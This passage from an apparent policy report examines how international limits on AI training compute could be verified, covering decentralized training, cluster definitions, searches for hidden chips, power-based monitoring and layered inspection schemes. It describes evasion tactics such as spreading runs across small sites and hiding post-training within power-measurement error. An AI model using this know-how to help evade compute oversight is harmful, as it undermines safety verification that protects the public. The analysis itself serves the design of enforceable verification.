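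Engineers reduce this traffic by giving each site its own copy of the model. Each copy trains separately for hundreds of steps, and then the sites average the changes. If they exchange 8-bit changes every 500 steps, the same model needs only 16 gigabits per second, which a large data center can easily buy. The model learns somewhat less this way because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the loss tends to grow with the number of copies.

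In 2024, Prime Intellect gave an early public demonstration by training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using up to 14 servers on three continents. The company reported that the chips were computing for 83% to 96% of the time, so waiting for distant sites took up at most about a sixth of the chip-time. By the rule of thumb, the run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 in the state laws. The run is good evidence that the method works, but because it was so small, it is only weak evidence of how much chip-time a frontier run would lose.

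The fiber-linked data centers that Epoch AI foresees for the largest runs would help developers get enough power, but each site would still be large enough to detect. A developer trying to hide a run would choose smaller sites and accept a larger loss of efficiency.

Scher and colleagues wrote their definition of a cluster with this tactic in mind. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job. Under the last test, INTELLECT-1's 14 servers would have been one cluster, though each probably held only eight chips. But an inspector has to know about the shared job to apply that test, and slow links carry little traffic that could reveal it.

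The definition therefore also counts any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips as a covered cluster, whatever its speed. Full training with the usual software needs about 12 bytes of memory per weight, so an uncovered site could hold a complete copy of a model with at most about 107 billion weights. That is enough for INTELLECT-1 but far too little for a trillion-weight model. For models up to that size, twelve sites of 16 H100s each could together perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, before any slowdown from the distance between them.

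### Finding hidden chips as limits fall

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that as compute limits fall, the search for hidden chips fails first. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and they leave fewer traces because they employ fewer people.

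Koopmanschap and Barten expect the other two tasks, monitoring declared sites and tracking chips, to remain feasible because inspectors can deal with each chip individually. If monitoring at a declared site leaves doubts, inspectors can have its power cut off. If chip tracking fails, governments can halt production at the few factories that matter. Good tracking would also make the search for hidden clusters easier, since inspectors would need to find only the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. They guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort, which sets a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

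Their argument is convincing for pretraining, which needs a large hidden site. A developer doing forbidden post-training may not need to hide a site, because a monitored data center has more than enough chips for the work. In the most favorable test of power records described earlier, which used A100 chips, undeclared work equal to 5.9% of the hardware's maximum could have gone undetected. If that result held for H100s, a developer could hide 10^23 FLOP within the margin of error over 90 days at any monitored site with more than about 220 of them. Efforts to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work could then fail as early as the search for hidden chips.

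Cutting the power would still stop the run, but it would also stop every permitted use of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it is an open question whether external monitoring devices can cover every kind of chip. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which are enough for the smallest fine-tuning jobs.

### Gathering the chips and restricting research

Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They therefore propose relying on each government's powers over its own territory. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100e into declared facilities, using sales records, mandatory reports and interviews with technicians to find them. They would update the register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving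 any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, which would prevent anyone from hiding working chips by reporting them scrapped.

Before any run above 10^22 FLOP at a declared facility, the developer would give inspectors its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. The run could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors could tell fine-tuning from pretraining by reading the code, whereas power measurements distinguish the two unreliably. Both of Evon's main training stages would have needed approval.

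The plan is weaker outside the declared facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which they consider impractical for a violator. At the same rate, the owner of one permitted, unmonitored cluster could break the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the cluster limit might have to fall to 8 H100e, but that would only double the time.

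Restrictions on research are meant to stop training methods from improving, so that runs as small as 10^23 FLOP achieve only roughly what they do now. Scher and colleagues think the restrictions could be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also identify methods that make much better use of fine-tuning as a major risk to the agreement.

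However, small runs can already improve a model substantially with existing methods. Luo and colleagues nearly doubled a model's score on a coding test with at most 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/75 of the level at which inspectors would have to approve a run. The plan therefore depends on whether the models in circulation when it takes effect are safe to modify. Scher and colleagues say that if a model could already cause a catastrophe, an agreement would also have to control inference, which would require more intrusive measures. They chose their limits for the algorithms of mid-2025 and warn that delay would make the plan less effective.

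States could also phase in the requirement, with the largest sites declared first. Scher and colleagues point to the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, which exempted underground tests because they were hard to detect. They warn that a gradual schedule would give governments more time to hide chips.

### Overlapping checks on large runs

Baker and colleagues' plan covers only runs that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 60 days at 35% utilization would perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the plan's coverage begins near the EU's 10^25 threshold. The plan counts chips under one controller as a single cluster even when they are in many places, so it would still cover a pretraining run divided among sites.

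Within that range, Baker and colleagues want each of their six layers of verification to be able to detect a violation without the others. A violator who fooled the security features built into the chips would still face devices that intercept network traffic, sensors that measure power, and staff who might report the violation. Each layer has to check both declared work and undeclared chips, and they note that a layer is only as strong as its weakest check. A layer that verified every declared run would still miss a run on hidden chips.

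The largest post-training runs would be covered. Cursor's training of Composer 2 used an estimated 2,300 to 9,300 Blackwell chips for 90 days, which is about the size Baker and colleagues have in mind. The RL for Grok 4 was probably far larger. Evon's fine-tuning and Mercor's RL run would not be covered. Baker and colleagues expect methods that rely on random samples and approximate measurements to have trouble distinguishing small violations from noise.

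Baker and colleagues think two of the six layers, the security features in chips and the devices that intercept traffic between them, might still work for small uses of frontier models. Both could give inspectors a full view of the code and data. Power sensors probably couldn't help, since a small job would be within their margin of error, and whistleblowers are less likely when only a few people know about the job. Baker and colleagues are discussing running models, but their reasons apply equally to post-training.

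Baker and colleagues say both of those layers need substantial research before they would be hard to evade, and owners may have to replace chips that lack adequate security. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop security features that could resist a capable state afraid of being caught. They guess that fitting these features to existing chips would take another one to two years if inspectors already know where the chips are.
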